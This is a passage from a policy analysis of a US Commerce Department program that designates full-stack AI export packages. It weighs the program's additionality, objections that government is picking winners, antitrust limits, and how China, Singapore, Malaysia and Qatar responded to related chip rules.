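Advocacy can also put buyers off. Winter-Levy and Tawil warn that visible US involvement may be a liability in many countries, because governments want American technology without looking dependent on Washington. A call from the US ambassador could lead such a buyer to choose another supplier.

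The government can also do much more than advocate for single packages. An agreement like the one the U.S. Department of Commerce reached with Qatar settles between governments what a company would otherwise have to argue for sale by sale. A chip maker would probably prefer another such agreement to another designation.

### A hypothetical purchase in Malaysia

The following example applies the real rules to invented companies, prices and waiting times. A Malaysian telephone company wants to sell AI services in Malay to local businesses. It has $50 million to spend and needs about 1,000 advanced chips, a model and security software. It is comparing two American offers with the same chips and the same price. One is a designated package, and the other is from a US cloud company with no designation ("the rival").

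**Promotion.** A commercial officer at the US embassy shows the telephone company the menu and arranges a meeting with the designated consortium. The rival has to find the customer itself, though it can still ask Commerce for the help available to any exporter, and the embassy may well provide it. The meeting gives the designated package an advantage if the telephone company didn't already know the suppliers, but it probably makes no difference if the company has bought from the rival for ten years.

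If the Malaysian telephone company owns the chips, both sellers need a license. If an ordinary application took fourteen weeks and a priority one took six, the designated package could arrive eight weeks earlier, its largest advantage in this example. Licensing officers would still ask both sellers the same questions, and both applications would be at risk of denial if the telephone company planned to rent most of the capacity to Chinese firms.

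The rival now offers instead to put the chips in its own data center near Kuala Lumpur and rent the computing power to the telephone company. Because the chips go to a US-headquartered company, the exporter needs no license if it meets the reporting requirements. The rival can ship immediately, while the designated package still has to wait six weeks for priority review.

The designated consortium could do the same if one of its members is an American cloud provider. Neither seller would then need a license, so priority would be worth nothing to either. Priority might still be an advantage if the buyer insists on owning the chips. A telephone company may do so because it wants physical control of its equipment, perhaps because its customers include government agencies.

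**Finance.** If the telephone company buys the chips, it may want a loan with American backing. Commerce refers the designated deal to the Export-Import Bank, while the rival's customer applies without a referral, so the designated deal may get an answer sooner. The terms should be similar, because the bank would apply the same standards to the same buyer. If the telephone company rents from the rival instead, it doesn't need a loan for the chips, since the rival has paid for them.

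With these numbers, designation gets a company an introduction, saves it eight weeks and may bring a faster answer from a bank. That could win a close contest. But the choice between owning and renting affects the timetable more than designation does, and the sellers and the buyer decide that themselves.

### Would the sales have happened anyway?

In both versions of the Malaysian example, the telephone company buys from a US company, so the designation might move a sale from one US company to another without adding to US exports. Winter-Levy and Tawil's main complaint, made before Commerce had designated anyone, was similar. They wrote that the program risked "mostly claiming credit for deals" that American firms would have closed without it.

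They judge the program by its additionality, meaning how far public support leads to sales that would not have happened otherwise. They point out that the first project the government marketed under the program was an AI data center in South Korea, a close ally where American suppliers were already well established. They would prefer to focus on large "swing states" that might otherwise buy a Chinese system and find it hard to switch later.

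The South Korean case suggests that a deal in a friendly country can still be stuck on something only a government can fix, but it doesn't prove much. Nobody has said what the obstacle was, and it was probably not an export license. AMD's system in Saudi Arabia also fits the complaint, since it was running with paying customers two months before AMD received its designations. If Commerce later counts the expansion of that system as a success of the program, there will be reason to doubt that claim.

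Commerce's rules partly address whether government support would change a deal's outcome. They favor proposals where US officials could sway a buyer's choice between American and Chinese technology, which is in effect an additionality test. But Commerce may also designate packages for any other market, and first-round consortia didn't need a buyer. The effect of support depends on the particular deal, and most of these packages had no deal to examine, so officials will have to apply the test later, each time a consortium asks for help.

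The second round solves this problem by requiring each applicant to name a specific opportunity, so officials can ask what is blocking it. But a deal that is far enough along to describe in an application is also more likely to close without help.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's best evidence that its help works is the $383 billion in commercial deals that it says its advocacy has won since January 20, 2025 (*Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals*, October 22, 2026). The total covers 216 signed contracts in all industries, with $322.6 billion of American content, and is more than five times the $73.4 billion for the same period of the Biden administration.

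Companies with official backing signed contracts worth $383 billion, but that total includes any they would have won without that backing. Advocacy brought in about $38 billion if it decided the outcome for a tenth of the total by value, and over $190 billion if it decided half. The total would be the same in either case, or if advocacy had decided nothing.

The comparison with the Biden years has the same weakness. The contracts average almost $1.8 billion each, so a few very large orders can change the total a lot. Advocacy may have become more effective, or officials may have backed bigger deals. Officials also have a strong incentive to back bids that look likely to win, which would make their record look good even if they never changed a buyer's mind.

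The complaint is strongest against advocacy. It is weaker against licensing, because a sale that legally requires a license can't go ahead without one, and a buyer tired of waiting may turn to Huawei. But priority only shortens a delay that the government itself imposes, and it may lengthen the delay for another American exporter. For finance, the strength of the complaint depends largely on the lenders. By law, the Export-Import Bank and the Development Finance Corporation are supposed to supplement private capital rather than compete with it, so they should ask whether a commercial bank would have made the loan anyway.

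Winter-Levy and Tawil suggest requiring each company to name the obstacle blocking its deal and explain how federal support would remove it. A company could exaggerate, but an embassy can check a claim like "the Indonesian regulator won't tell us which data has to stay in the country", unlike "we would benefit from government engagement". The requirement is worth insisting on because BIS has a limited number of licensing officers and embassies have a limited number of commercial officers, and time they spend on sales that would go through anyway is unavailable for sales that need help.

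They also admit that their own test has a drawback, because deals that need government support to happen are the ones most likely to become white elephants, expensive projects that nobody would have built for their own sake. Commerce would change nothing by supporting only safe deals, but if it supports only deals that would fail without its help, some will fail anyway after public money has gone into them. The best candidates are sound projects with one specific obstacle that a government can remove, such as a slow license or a buyer who needs insurance against political risk, but there may not be enough of these to fill 33 packages.

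## The objection that government is picking winners

A government "picks winners" when it chooses the companies it expects to succeed and helps them ahead of their rivals. Economists mostly use the phrase as a criticism. The export program is open to it because the Commerce Secretary decides, largely at his own discretion, which packages get federal help.

### Who objected after November 15

The clearest direct reaction came from Scott Lincicome, an economist at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. In *The True Scandal of the Nvidia Saga*, a Bloomberg column of November 18, Lincicome (2026) called on the government to end its "new push for codified 'national champions'". He gave the plan only half a sentence in a column mainly about the shares the government has acquired in private companies and the cut it takes of chip sales to China. He doesn't explain why the case against those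 policies should also apply to help with exports.

The day before, the Open Markets Institute, an antimonopoly group, had called government stakes in AI companies "fundamentally unworkable" in *The Corner Newsletter* (2026). But Commerce doesn't acquire shares when it designates a package. No response to the designations has come to light from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, the R Street Institute or the American Economic Liberties Project, though they may have commented somewhere less prominent. Members of Congress from both parties attacked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the same weeks, but over Nvidia chips reaching China.

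The fuller arguments are older, and most of their authors were writing about government ownership. They still yield four objections to the export program.

### Officials can't know which companies will succeed

1. Nobody can yet tell which AI companies will last.
2. Officials know less about the market than investors do, and they don't lose their own money when they are wrong.
3. Government support moves customers and capital toward the companies officials choose.

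So the program will move customers and capital toward some companies that would otherwise have lost them to better ones.

The Cato Institute (2026) warned on June 10 that it was too early in AI's development for the government to invest in likely winners. David McGarry of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance had gone further in January, arguing in *Picking Losers* (2026) that the companies governments favor very often turn out to be losers, with Intel as his example.

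Even Nvidia's future is less certain than its size suggests. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Henriques (2026) wrote on December 3, in *Chipping away at the myth of the indispensable company*, that its lead in AI chips is "narrowing fast" as American rivals improve. Anyone who had picked Nvidia as the sole champion in 2025 might already doubt that choice.

But Commerce designated packages led by both Nvidia and AMD, not a sole champion, and it left the final choice to foreign buyers. If AMD's chips turn out to be better value, a hospital in Jordan can buy them even if no official predicted that. This reply seems right to me about designation, because Commerce needs to know much less to designate a company than to buy a tenth of it.

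Offering many packages doesn't protect against a mistake they all share, though. Commerce required all 33 to cover the full stack. If most foreign buyers turn out to want only a model to run on machines they already own, Commerce will have backed the wrong product in every case. The second application round drops the full-stack requirement, which looks like a sensible hedge.

Baker, an economist who opposes government purchases of AI shares, offers a more general reply by comparing industrial policy to a diet, which people have even if they don't think about it. When the US government built highways, it favored cars over trains whether or not anyone intended that. American embassies also helped some exporters more than others before the program existed, so abolishing it wouldn't make the government neutral.

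### What happened when exporters lost federal credit

If officials mostly support the wrong companies, withdrawing that support should do little harm, and capital should move to better uses. The United States ran something close to a test of this with the Export-Import Bank (EXIM).

Congress let the bank's authority lapse in July 2015 and restored it that December. But the bank's board then lacked enough members to approve any deal above $10 million until May 2019. Its new financing fell from about $20 billion in 2014 to about $5 billion in 2016.

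In *EXIM's Exit*, Adrien Matray, Karsten Müller and colleagues compared exporters that had relied on the bank with similar companies that hadn't, before and after the shutdown. Exports fell by about $4.50 for each dollar of lost credit. The affected companies also cut investment and jobs, and the economists found no sign that the bank had mainly been supporting unproductive firms.

That is good evidence against the strong version of the objection, that public support for exporters is simply waste. Many of the companies were large, but they still couldn't easily replace the bank's credit, and foreign competitors could still borrow from their own governments' export banks. An American AI company bidding against a state-financed Chinese one may be in a similar position.

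The study can't show that a designation increases exports, because it measured the effect of losing actual credit, and a designated consortium gets only a referral to a lender. The study's average implies about $450 million in extra exports if EXIM lends $100 million that it wouldn't have lent otherwise, and none if EXIM rejects the consortium.

The companies and products are also different. EXIM's traditional customers buy things like aircraft and turbines, which last for decades and make decent collateral, while AI chips do neither. The shutdown is also evidence about the average exporter that used the bank before 2015, whereas Commerce mainly needs to know which AI exporters to help now.

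### Support entrenches the companies that are already large

1. Large companies can most easily assemble a full stack and show experience abroad.
2. Designated companies may get licenses and introductions sooner than their rivals.
3. Customers seldom change AI suppliers once their data and software depend on one.

So help given now could leave large companies with a lead that newcomers can't win back.

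The program's supporters largely agree with the third premise. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that former Trump officials founded, argued for the program before the designations. Its *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* predicts that whoever has the largest ecosystem of developers and users will win. It cites CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. So many researchers and AI developers have learned CUDA that switching to another company's chips means rewriting code.

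The institute wants this kind of lock-in to work against Chinese suppliers, but it would work just as well against an American start-up. A ministry in Kenya that has built its systems around CUDA has the same reason to refuse chips from a new company in Texas as it has to refuse Huawei's.

Defenders of the plan usually reply that more companies can join, since Commerce has no cap on designations. This partly answers the objection, but a start-up that joins in 2028 may find that the customers it wanted have already chosen other companies.

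Commerce's openness creates another difficulty for its defenders, because designating more rivals makes the plan look less like favoritism but also makes it harder to see why these companies needed help. LPE Project's *the dilemma of picking winners* warns that the public can no longer change course once a company is too important to fail. But it also defends picking winners in some cases, because often only one or two companies can do what the government needs. It argues that if many domestic companies could already do the job, there would be no compelling reason for special treatment. Commerce found 19 companies able to lead a package.

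The Commerce Department could argue that only a government can speed up slow export licensing, but that is a reason to speed it up for every exporter.

### Subsidies and competition in China

In *Industrial Policy and Competition* (2015), Philippe Aghion and colleagues tested whether the way a government spreads its support matters. They used data on medium and large Chinese companies from 1998 to 2007 and looked at subsidies, tax holidays, loans and tariffs.

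The idea behind the paper is that companies can avoid competition by making different products. Suppose two Chinese manufacturers could both make solar panels, but one makes cheap lamps instead so they don't have to compete for customers. If the government supports solar panels and funds both companies, both may stay in that market, and each then has to innovate to get ahead of the other. If the government gives all the money to one company, that company has much less reason to innovate.

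The economists measured competition with the Lerner index, the gap between price and cost as a share of the price. If a company sells a product for $100 and it costs $80 to make, the index is 0.2. A lower index suggests more competition. They found that support raised productivity growth more when it went to competitive industries, or when the government spread it over many companies in an industry. Support that encouraged younger and more productive companies also did well.

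The finding is somewhat encouraging for Commerce, which designated packages from direct rivals. But the economists measured how the money was distributed, so counting packages isn't the right test. They used the Herfindahl index, which sums the squares of each company's share. If all 33 packages got equal help, the index would be about 0.03. If one got 90 percent and the other 32 split the rest, it would be about 0.81, close to the maximum of 1. The list of packages would be the same in both cases, so no one could tell them apart unless Commerce published who receives loans, priority licenses and advocacy.

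The result may not apply to AI exports. Most of the Chinese companies were ordinary manufacturers that received money or protection at home, while American AI companies would get help selling abroad. The paper measured productivity, so it can't show whether the program would win customers from Huawei. It is also better evidence about how to run an industrial policy than about whether to have one, because Chinese officials didn't hand out support at random, and some of the industries that did well might have done well without it.

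### Discretion rewards political access

1. The Secretary has no scoring formula and need not explain a rejection.
2. Companies with access to him or to the president can press their case in private.
3. Outsiders can't see the proposals, so they can't detect a decision made for the wrong reasons.

So well-connected companies will tend to do better than their proposals deserve.

The Nvidia affair is a large part of the case for this objection. According to press reports summarized by Lincicome, Lutnick's family and former investment firm had invested heavily in Nvidia and in Southeast Asian data centers that used its chips. Lutnick had also intervened to help Nvidia export advanced chips, against the views of other officials. Trump bought Nvidia stock a week before his administration loosened the rules on one of its chips, the H200, and his holding may have exceeded $60 million by the end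 of August. Lincicome adds that nobody has yet shown that these facts are connected.

Trump then helped decide who would run the company. After Jensen Huang resigned, Trump said publicly that he would love to see Huang get a second chance, and later told CNBC, "I made the deal." Sonnenfeld and Henriques report that by December 3, Huang was back as chief executive and testifying before the Senate Banking Committee.

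Several senators criticized the Commerce Department over chips reaching China:

- Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, told Lutnick in a letter that he had failed to enforce export controls. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026) was online by November 16.
- Tom Cotton, the Republican who chairs the Intelligence Committee, said Lutnick had ignored his "many letters" of warning, as Krasteva (2026), in *Republican Senator Calls Out Top Trump Goon Over Chip Disaster*, reported on November 21. Faisal (2026), in *Top Republican Senator Says Lutnick Ignored His Warnings on AI Chips*, dates the interview to the day before.
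- John Kennedy, also a Republican, asked whether the department had "knowingly allowed" China to get the chips. Camp (2026), in *Sen. Kennedy Wonders If Commerce Dept. 'Knowingly Allowed' China to Get American* AI chips, reported this on November 22.
- Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, put Trump and Lutnick at the center of a "huge corruption scandal" on December 3, according to Common Dreams' *Warren Puts Trump and Lutnick at Center of 'Huge Corruption Scandal'* (2026).

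None of them is known to have objected to the designations. Someone who thinks Lutnick mishandled Nvidia's exports has a reason to distrust his other decisions, but that isn't evidence about how he chose the packages.

Warren had made a criticism more closely related to the program that summer. Stanciuc (2026), in *Warren accuses AI firms of using trade deals to escape oversight*, reported on July 23 that she accused AI companies of turning disputed questions of regulation into trade concessions. If she is right, a company could use its access to officials not only to get a place on a menu but also to get the US government to press a foreign government to drop a rule.

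A little evidence weighs against favoritism. Anthropic is a partner in two designated packages, although Commerce had ordered it in June to cut off foreign users of its newest models. If the department were rewarding only companies it favored, it might have objected to those packages. But Anthropic leads neither, so the department may have based its approval on the lead companies.

Publishing the names of the rejected applicants would help, but it wouldn't settle the matter. Large companies lobby more than small ones and can also put together better packages. If Commerce turned out to have approved more companies with lobbyists, either the lobbying or the better packages could be the reason.

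The program's defenders can also reply that there isn't much to lobby for, because finance isn't guaranteed, a shortcoming the America First Policy Institute complains about. EXIM had about $100 billion in lending capacity in September 2025, but its chair planned to use it for critical minerals, nuclear energy and natural gas. The International Development Finance Corporation has a limit of $205 billion over six years, but has never committed more than $12 billion in one year. For comparison, America's five largest builders of AI infrastructure planned to spend $660 billion to $690 billion in 2026.

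The institute wants Trump or Congress to reserve up to a quarter of both agencies' capacity, about $75 billion, for the program. It also suggests requiring exporters to sell through the program's consortia in countries where chips are likely to be diverted to China. A company without a designated package might then be unable to sell chips there. If Commerce or Congress followed this advice, supporters could no longer reply that the benefit of being chosen is small.

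### Packages built by rivals can weaken competition

1. A consortium can bring together companies that compete with each other in the United States.
2. To make a joint offer, they may have to discuss prices, costs and who will sell where.
3. They can use what they learn when they compete at home.

So a program meant for foreign customers could raise prices for American ones.

Suppose two security companies belong to the same consortium and agree that one will serve Indonesia and the other Brazil. In the process, each learns the lowest price the other can accept. When both later bid for a contract with a hospital in Ohio, neither needs to cut its price as far as it would if it had to guess the other's limit. This risk is probably greatest in a large consortium like Nvidia's.

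The risk to competition is much smaller when the members sell different layers of the package. A chip company and a model developer aren't rivals, and working together may lower the package's price. When they set prices separately, each adds a markup without considering the sales the other will lose, so both may earn more by jointly setting a lower price.

US antitrust law has long treated exports more leniently than domestic trade. The main statute, the Sherman Act, makes it illegal for competitors to fix prices or divide up customers, but Congress has made three relevant exceptions or limits:

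| Law | What it does for exporters | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Webb-Pomerene Act (1918) | Exempts associations that exist only to export | Covers goods but not services; members may not restrain trade in the United States or harm a competing American exporter |
| Export Trading Company Act (1982) | Lets Commerce, with the Justice Department's agreement, issue a certificate that protects specified export conduct | Covers services too, but protects only what the certificate describes |
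| Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act (1982) | Puts most export conduct outside the Sherman Act | Doesn't apply if the conduct directly and substantially affects American commerce or another American exporter |

The Webb-Pomerene Act fits AI badly, because a consortium that sells servers might qualify while one that sells cloud computing or access to a model probably wouldn't. The Export Trading Company Act is more useful. The government can't prosecute the holder of a certificate under that act for antitrust violations if the certificate covers the conduct, and private parties that sue can recover only their actual losses, not the triple damages normally awarded in antitrust cases.

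Designation does not protect a consortium from the Sherman Act, because Commerce has no power to waive the Act by publishing a notice. A consortium that wants protection has to apply separately for a certificate, although it would apply to the same part of the department, the International Trade Administration.

Encouragement from officials doesn't protect companies either. In 1940, in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil*, the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had worked together to raise gasoline prices. The companies argued that federal officials had known about their buying program and approved of it. The Court held that this wouldn't have given them immunity, because Congress had set out a procedure for getting it and the companies hadn't followed it. A company that discussed its American prices at a meeting in a US embassy would be in the same position.

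An American exemption also doesn't bind foreign authorities. In the 1988 *Wood Pulp* case, the European Court of Justice allowed the European Commission to apply European competition law to foreign pulp producers that sold into Europe. It rejected the American companies' argument that the Webb-Pomerene Act prevented this.

The law therefore covers the worst cases, if someone enforces it. Companies could ask for more protection. AI developers were already seeking an antitrust exemption so that they could discuss safety with each other. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called this a "ruse" on October 7. Companies facing antitrust cases at home could also use their status as a defense, arguing that a breakup would hurt a champion that Washington needs against China. Surnow (2026), in *National Security and Competition Policy*, a November 23 paper from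 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, proposes two tests for judging the security effects of antitrust actions. Courts and regulators would need something like these tests to distinguish real security problems from claims made to avoid antitrust enforcement.

### The reply that China backs its own companies

The program's supporters think competition with China matters most. A foreign buyer who can get a complete, state-backed system from Huawei may not want to assemble an American one from five suppliers. If American companies can make a comparable offer only by cooperating, their cooperation gives the buyer more choice.

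The America First Policy Institute reports that China spent over $1 trillion on its Belt and Road Initiative, a program of foreign infrastructure projects, between 2013 and 2023. It also reports that the share of Chinese embassy announcements about AI cooperation rose from 2 percent in 2022 to more than 10 percent in 2025. Also in 2025, Transsion, Africa's largest smartphone company, built AI models from DeepSeek and Alibaba into its phones. The institute concludes that over 40 percent of Africa's smartphone users now default to Chinese AI. This is probably too high, since it appears to be Transsion's share of the market, and people who bought their phones earlier wouldn't necessarily have the AI models.

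The institute also reports that American companies hold just over half of the world semiconductor market and have led it since 1997. The United States therefore has a lot to lose, but its companies built their lead long before the program existed.

China's support for its own companies is a good reason to help American companies with sales that would otherwise go to a subsidized rival. But it doesn't resolve the worries about political access or entrenchment, because a government can compete with China and still favor its friends.

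### How a designation differs from ownership

In August 2025, the US government acquired 433 million shares of Intel, a 9.9 percent stake that made it the company's largest shareholder. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, puts the price at $8.9 billion, or about $20.50 a share. Much of the money came from grants the government had already promised Intel under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support American chip manufacturing.

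The same month, Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15 percent of their sales of certain AI chips to China. In December he announced that the government would take 25 percent of Nvidia's H200 sales there. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the administration collects the money through a tariff on chips that enter the United States from Taiwan and then go on to China. Lincicome estimates that the tariff had raised up to $333 million by the end of September 2026. At a rate of 25 percent, that would mean about $1.3 billion of imported chips.

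Both arrangements still seemed to be in place in mid-November, when Lincicome called for an end to them.

| | Designated package | Intel stake | China chip sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government gets | No shares or payment | 433 million shares | A 25 percent tariff on the chips |
| What the company gets | A chance of federal help | $8.9 billion, much of it already promised | Permission to make the sales |
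| Does the government earn more if the company does well? | Not directly | Yes, if the shares rise | Yes, if it sells more of these chips to China |

Lincicome's main argument is that officials can't regulate a company fairly when the government profits from its sales. He says an official who decides whether a chip sale is dangerous shouldn't "collect a commission on it". The government's incentive is sizable, since every $1 rise in Intel's share price is worth $433 million to it, more than Lincicome estimates it has made in total from the chip tariff.

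This argument doesn't apply to a designation, because the government earns nothing directly from it. Someone who accepts all of Lincicome's points about Intel could still support the export program. To add the program to his list, he would need to rely on the weaker point that officials who promote a program want it to look successful. Commerce both advertises the packages and licenses the chips in them, so its licensing officers could feel pressure to approve a sale that would bring good publicity. But the department has handled both export promotion and export controls for decades, and it would still do both if the program ended.

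In practice, the same officials handle both kinds of policy. Lincicome counts 41 companies with equity deals since June 2025, 27 of them arranged by Commerce. One of the deals, a $1.6 billion package for the mining company USA Rare Earth, depends on $1.5 billion that Lutnick's former firm, Cantor Fitzgerald, is to raise from private investors. Commerce is also promoting packages from AMD and Nvidia while the government owns a tenth of their competitor Intel. That stake would, if anything, give the government a financial reason to help AMD and Nvidia less. *The Big AI State* (Chen 2026), a January brief for the research group Data & Society, had already described foreign market access and equity stakes as parts of a single industrial policy.

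A designation could also lead to public ownership indirectly. The Development Finance Corporation can buy shares in a project, so the government might end up owning part of a data center it had helped a consortium sell. That would not make the government a shareholder in the companies that supplied the chips and models.

OpenAI may test the distinction. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has talked about giving the government 5 percent of the company and wants other AI developers to do the same, according to *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a July discussion from the Council on Foreign Relations. Unlike Intel in 2025, OpenAI isn't struggling to raise money, so the government couldn't justify the stake as a rescue. If the deal went ahead, US diplomats who recommended OpenAI's package to foreign governments would be promoting a company their own government partly owned.

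## How foreign governments responded

China, Singapore and Malaysia responded within two days to the new chip rule that the Commerce Department released on November 16, 2026. Chinese officials called the rule coercion, Singapore's prime minister offered to help American inspectors, and Malaysia's trade minister told data center operators to comply. None of the three is known to have commented on the 33 packages released the same day or on the Journal's report about national champions. Their statements still matter for the export program, because a government that buys a package will depend on the same kind of American permission that the rule changed.

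Other governments may well have responded too, but it is unclear whether the European Commission or the governments of France, Germany, the UK, India, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Thailand, Indonesia, Brazil, Qatar, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates commented on the plan.

### What the plan asks of a buyer

If Brazil's tax authority wanted an AI system to spot fraudulent returns and an American diplomat showed it the available packages, it would have to choose among offers that American companies designed and American officials approved. None of the packages contains a Chinese model, so staff who already use one would have to run it separately. The second application round gives buyers more influence because it is built around particular deals.

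The authority may also have to accept American security conditions. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposed several in comments to the Commerce Department in December 2025. The chips would have to stay at an agreed site, the sellers would keep records of the chips' locations, and BIS, the export control office, could inspect the site and the records. For risky destinations, IFP suggested chips that can verify their own location. It also suggested requiring the buyer's government to act against smuggling. The department's agreement with Qatar contains similar conditions.

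After the purchase, the authority would depend on the United States for whatever it needs next. The chips it owns will keep running, but it will want newer ones in a few years, and exporters have needed a license to send them to Brazil since November 19. If the authority instead rents a model from an American cloud, the supplier can withdraw it in a day, as Anthropic did with two of its models in June on the US government's orders.

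### China's ministries

On November 17, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the chip rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Guo said the United States was interfering with normal trade between China and other countries, and that China would take "necessary steps" to protect its interests.

The commerce ministry was slightly more conciliatory the same evening. According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), a spokesperson said China firmly opposed the rule but hoped to settle the matter through consultation. The ministry threatened countermeasures only if Washington persisted. Trump was on his way to a summit in Shenzhen, which may explain the softer tone. The ministry's full answer, printed in Chinese in 每日经济新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就美商务部发布限制远程获取先进半导体相关措施答记者问*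 (2026), is six sentences long, all about the rule.

In these articles, the state media outlets Xinhua and Global Times were passing on what officials had said. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, summarized the Journal's report for Chinese readers on November 16, and the Chinese news agency 财联社 reported the 33 packages a day later. Neither quoted an official, so their articles are evidence of little more than that the news reached China.

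On October 20, after Washington ordered civilian federal agencies to stop using Chinese AI, China's commerce ministry said Chinese AI companies provided "safe and reliable services for global users" and obeyed the laws of the countries they worked in. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) also reports the ministry's complaint that the ban undermined fair competition. China would probably object in similar terms to an export program menu that excludes its models, but it had not seen that menu in October.

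### What China offers instead

In October, Beijing cleared DeepSeek and MiniMax to take their models overseas, as Stan mentioned. That was before the Journal's story, so the decision can't have been a reaction to it.

The clearance weakens the argument that buying Chinese AI frees the buyer from Washington. If Beijing has to clear a company before it can sell abroad, Beijing can presumably withdraw the clearance, so the buyer still depends on a foreign government's permission. Open-weight models are a partial exception. A Brazilian agency that has downloaded one can keep running it whatever either government decides, although it may not get the next version.

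China's larger problem is hardware. IFP cites estimates that Chinese factories made 200,000 to 805,000 AI chips in 2025, too few for China's own needs. It estimates that American vendors produced roughly 11 million that year, extrapolating from 4.8 million in 2023 at 50 percent growth a year. That is 14 to 55 American chips for every Chinese one, before accounting for the difference in quality. China's output may have grown since, but IFP expected that China would struggle to supply both itself and foreign customers even if it made ten times as many chips.

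Chinese companies have adapted by selling small "all-in-one" machines, which combine chips, software and an open model and which customers can run on their own premises. Huawei and iFlytek, a Chinese AI company, advertise one with 16 processors to buyers in nearly 70 countries. IFP calculates that selling one machine to each of 70 countries would take only 1,120 chips, while Qatar alone may now buy up to 300,000 American chips. It isn't clear that Huawei and iFlytek have sold any of the machines abroad.

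Governments that want a large data center therefore have no real Chinese alternative for the hardware. The export program could still lose governments that only want a model, for example to answer citizens' tax questions, because they may be able to use a Chinese one.

### Singapore offers inspections

Singapore responded quickly, largely to protect its reputation. A government spokesperson said Singapore did not condone companies using their association with it to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). On November 17, Digital Minister Josephine Teo asked for "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*).

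Prime Minister Lawrence Wong gave the fullest answer the same day, saying that Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls but could help American officials check how companies there use their chips. *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) explains why Wong thought the damage would be manageable. Nvidia attributed 22 percent of its global revenue to Singapore, but only about 1 percent of the chips are used there, according to figures from 2025. Sellers send most of the rest straight to other countries. Wong was more worried about the small share that Singapore's own companies and data centers use.

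Under Singapore's offer, American officials could check equipment on its territory, and its companies would keep their access to American technology. These terms are close to what a buyer would have to accept under a package with strict security conditions. Teo and Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, agreed on November 17 to work out practical arrangements.

Singapore has gained little from its past cooperation, though. In June 2025, BIS worked with the Singapore government to inspect Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the center of the Nvidia affair. Seventeen months later, BIS still put Singapore on the list of countries where chips need a license. On December 1, Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised Singapore's cooperation and said he wanted it to "shape the standard for trusted AI data centres". AsiaOne's *Singapore can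 shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026) also quotes his assurance that "trustworthy entities" would keep their access, but he didn't say that Singapore would come off the list.

Uncertainty about Nvidia shipments was already causing trouble in Singapore. On November 27, Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong, who is also trade minister, said the government had not confirmed whether the company had halted server shipments to the country. A buyer comparing an American package with a Chinese one would notice that uncertainty.

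### Malaysia accepts some conditions

Malaysia had more to lose, because it has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021. On November 18, the day before the American rule took effect, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data center operators should comply with it, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that he also asked Washington to clarify how licensing would work and what the rule meant for data centers that serve third parties. The second question has more money at stake, since most data centers make money by renting computing power to others. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) adds that the government planned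 to notify 117 approved projects once Washington had officially told it the requirements.

Some of those projects depend on Chinese customers. Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that the rule may put these projects at risk, and that Malaysia took in 123.5 billion ringgit of data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026. The article is a journalist's analysis, not the government's position, but it helps explain why ministers chose their words carefully.

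Malaysian Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on December 1 that his country could accept American conditions on American companies, but not similar conditions on companies from China or anywhere else. "We will not agree to conditions that go beyond this threshold," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He had told Trump the same at a meeting in Manila.

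His statement does not closely match the November rule. He said American companies making chips in Malaysia may export them only to the United States, but the rule concerns advanced chips coming into Malaysia. He may have been describing separate trade negotiations or confusing them with the rule.

The American export rule applies whether or not Malaysian Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim agrees with it, because it binds the exporter. Someone must get an American license before a Malaysian company can receive Nvidia's best chips. If Malaysia refuses to restrict Chinese investors, the United States can refuse to license chips for the data centers those investors use.

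### Agreements in the Gulf

The Gulf states have dealt with the same problem by negotiating. On November 23, the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028. Up to 100,000 may go to QAI, the country's national AI company, and up to 200,000 to data centers that American companies operate there. The agreement sets requirements for physical security, remote access and checking customers' identities, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will monitor compliance.

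Two-thirds of the maximum would therefore be in Qatar under American management. Qatar would get the buildings, the jobs and some legal authority over them, while an American company would decide who can log in.

The U.S. Department of Commerce had approved smaller purchases in the region before. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements.

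All three countries accepted American conditions in return for chips, which is good evidence that some governments find the bargain worthwhile. This isn't evidence about the export program, because the department didn't link the Qatar agreement to it, and a deal of that size must have been under negotiation well before November 16. The approvals for G42 and Humain are even older. The figure of "up to" 300,000 chips is a limit on what sellers may ship, and nobody has to order that many.

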